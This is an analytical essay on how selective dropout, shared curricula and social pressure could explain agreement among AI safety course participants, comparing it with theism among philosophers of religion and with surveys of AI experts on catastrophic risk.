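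*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that AI experts who knew less about AI safety concepts were less concerned about the risks. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation) and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23. The paper suggests that unfamiliarity causes some of the scepticism. But scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, because people who found the first article they read unconvincing may have stopped before they learned the vocabulary. The correlation is weak, accounting for only about 5% of the variation.

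### Why philosophers of religion are mostly theists

Philosophers of religion are much more likely to be theists than philosophers in general. In a 2009 survey, about 70% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism, and 16% theism. Among the 101 respondents who specialised in the philosophy of religion, 20% favoured atheism and 69% theism, so the ratio of theists to atheists was about 15 times as high. At the finishing rates in the earlier example, it would take nearly six courses in a row for dropout to produce a gap that size.

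Most philosophers of religion are theists. This could be because they know the arguments best and the arguments favour theism, or because theists are more likely to choose the subject. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation. Survey answers suggest that most of these philosophers were theists before they specialised, and that among those who have changed their minds since, more have moved towards atheism or agnosticism than towards theism. If so, studying the arguments made them slightly less alike, and the theist majority is due entirely to who chose to enter the field.

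De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, surveyed philosophers of religion about how upbringing, education and personal experience had shaped their work. She concluded that these influences affect their views and, more tentatively, that this should worry them. She also cites experiments in which theists gave higher ratings to arguments for God's existence and atheists to arguments against it. Her earlier study, *Religious disagreement*, linked philosophers' assessments to their religious beliefs, their training and recent changes in their outlook.

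De Cruz expected her respondents to understate the influences on their own thinking, because they were reporting on themselves and philosophers like to see themselves as following arguments. Participants on an AI safety course probably do the same when they describe how they became concerned.

Some experts favour arguments they already agree with, and participants presumably judge readings in the same way. Someone who arrives worried about AI will tend to find the week 3 reading stronger than someone who arrives doubtful. Prior belief and reaction to the course would then be hard to separate as causes of selective attrition, and an organiser who corrected for one would partly correct for the other.

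The comparison with religion has limits. Hardly anyone grows up with a view on AI catastrophe, as many people do with a religion. Some disagreements about AI, such as whether a system resists being switched off, can also be tested within a few years, while no similar evidence seems likely to settle whether God exists.

The objection about selection also applies to people outside the speciality. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* points out that if selection explains why philosophers of religion tend to be theists, then the views of philosophers at large can't simply reflect the strength of the arguments either. Similarly, people who think advanced AI would be disastrous may avoid jobs building it, so low concern among engineers at AI companies is no more neutral a benchmark than high concern among AI safety researchers.

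### How much AI safety researchers agree

Members of the AI safety community agree that the risk is substantial but disagree widely about how large it is, which suggests that courses and hiring have not made their beliefs uniform. In an early 2021 survey of researchers working on long-term AI issues at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 91% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI systems pursuing unintended goals would make the future drastically worse than it could have been. In mid-2022, 48% of authors who had recently published at two major machine learning conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad long-term outcome, such as human extinction.

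The two surveys used different questions, so the gap between 91% and 48% is only a rough guide. Selection affects both, since people choose where to work and whether to reply. The "10% or more" category is also so broad that someone who says 10% would count as agreeing with Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who has put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%. People in the field who think the danger is extreme regularly argue with those who think it is moderate, and the two groups can favour quite different policies.

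Recent figures for the AI safety community alone are scarce. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited, and only ten were safety researchers. The experts rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives each group's average rating before its members had read anything.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
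|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

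Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of the ten rated the statements. With seven people, an average of 1.29 means that at least five strongly disagreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that nobody agreed. At least five strongly agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and nobody disagreed. So these seven were close to unanimous that the problem is serious.

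They agreed less on how it might arise. Their averages for the last three statements are nearer the middle of the scale, which means they either disagreed with one another or were unsure, and the published figures don't show which. They were also more inclined than academics and engineers to think that existing methods could produce AGI. These answers date from January 2025 or earlier, and opinions on that point in particular may have changed since.

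Seven people are too few to represent a field, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship in Cambridge, so they had probably read similar material and talked to one another. Also, only 87 of the survey's 111 respondents reached its final third, and the paper doesn't compare the early answers of those who left with those of respondents who stayed.

The experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that the risks were overstated and that we could switch a bad system off, while those who expected AIs to act as agents tended to reject both views. A course that lost people because of one belief would therefore also change how common the others were among those who finished, but not by much. The correlation between thinking AGI too distant to worry about and thinking the risks overstated was 0.33, so if finishers scored half a standard deviation lower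 on the first belief, we would expect them to score about a sixth of a standard deviation lower on the second.

Numerical estimates may be a poor measure of agreement. Some machine learning researchers will give a probability of catastrophe when surveyed, but distrust abstract arguments so much that they hold no stable view. Their answers might differ a good deal from month to month, so part of the measured spread would be noise.

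### What agreement is evidence of

Dropout is only one of several things that could make finishers agree. Participants all over the world read much the same curriculum, so people who have never met learn the same examples and answers to objections. Members of a group also adapt to one another, as the Finnish participant in 2021 noticed herself doing. Employers and grantmakers then choose among the finishers, and a fellowship that accepts one applicant in ten can select for opinions far more strongly than a course that loses a third of its participants. Some people may also agree because the arguments are good.

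Organisers could separate dropout from the rest with three numbers, all from the same question about AI risk:

1. the standard deviation of the whole intake's answers at admission
2. the standard deviation of the finishers' answers at admission
3. the standard deviation of the finishers' answers at the end

The difference between the first two is the effect of dropout, and the difference between the last two reflects changes of mind among people who stayed. In the evenly split example, dropout lowers the standard deviation from 10 to 9.7. If the finishers then moved halfway towards their average, it would fall to 4.9. Organisers who compared only 10 with 4.9 might blame dropout for a narrowing that mostly happened in the sessions.

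The 2021 programme has rough versions of the last two numbers, for career plans. The standard deviation of respondents' estimates fell by 13%, four or five times the percentage fall that dropout causes in the evenly split example. If respondents remembered their starting points roughly correctly, the sessions and other events that summer could have narrowed the spread more than dropout did.

The size of a change of mind doesn't show whether good arguments or social pressure caused it, since both would make people more alike. Timing might help a little, because someone who adapted to the group may drift back towards their old view once the meetings stop, while someone convinced by an argument should still be able to give it a year later. A follow-up survey would test this better by asking participants for the strongest objection to their own view than by asking only how concerned they are.

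None of these causes makes the shared belief false. Whether it is correct depends on the arguments and on how AI systems behave. People who think the Earth is 6,000 years old probably seldom finish a geology degree, and geologists would be more divided about its age if they did. Geologists are still right, because the evidence for an old Earth doesn't depend on who completed the degree. If selection explains part of the agreement among people who finish AI safety courses, an outsider should treat that agreement as weaker evidence than if the same number of people had reached the view independently.

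Unexpected changes of opinion are better evidence than the number of people who agree at the end of a course. An outsider would learn more from a course on which many initial sceptics became concerned, and few concerned people became sceptics, than from one on which everybody finished in agreement. The outsider would still need to know how many sceptics had started the course.
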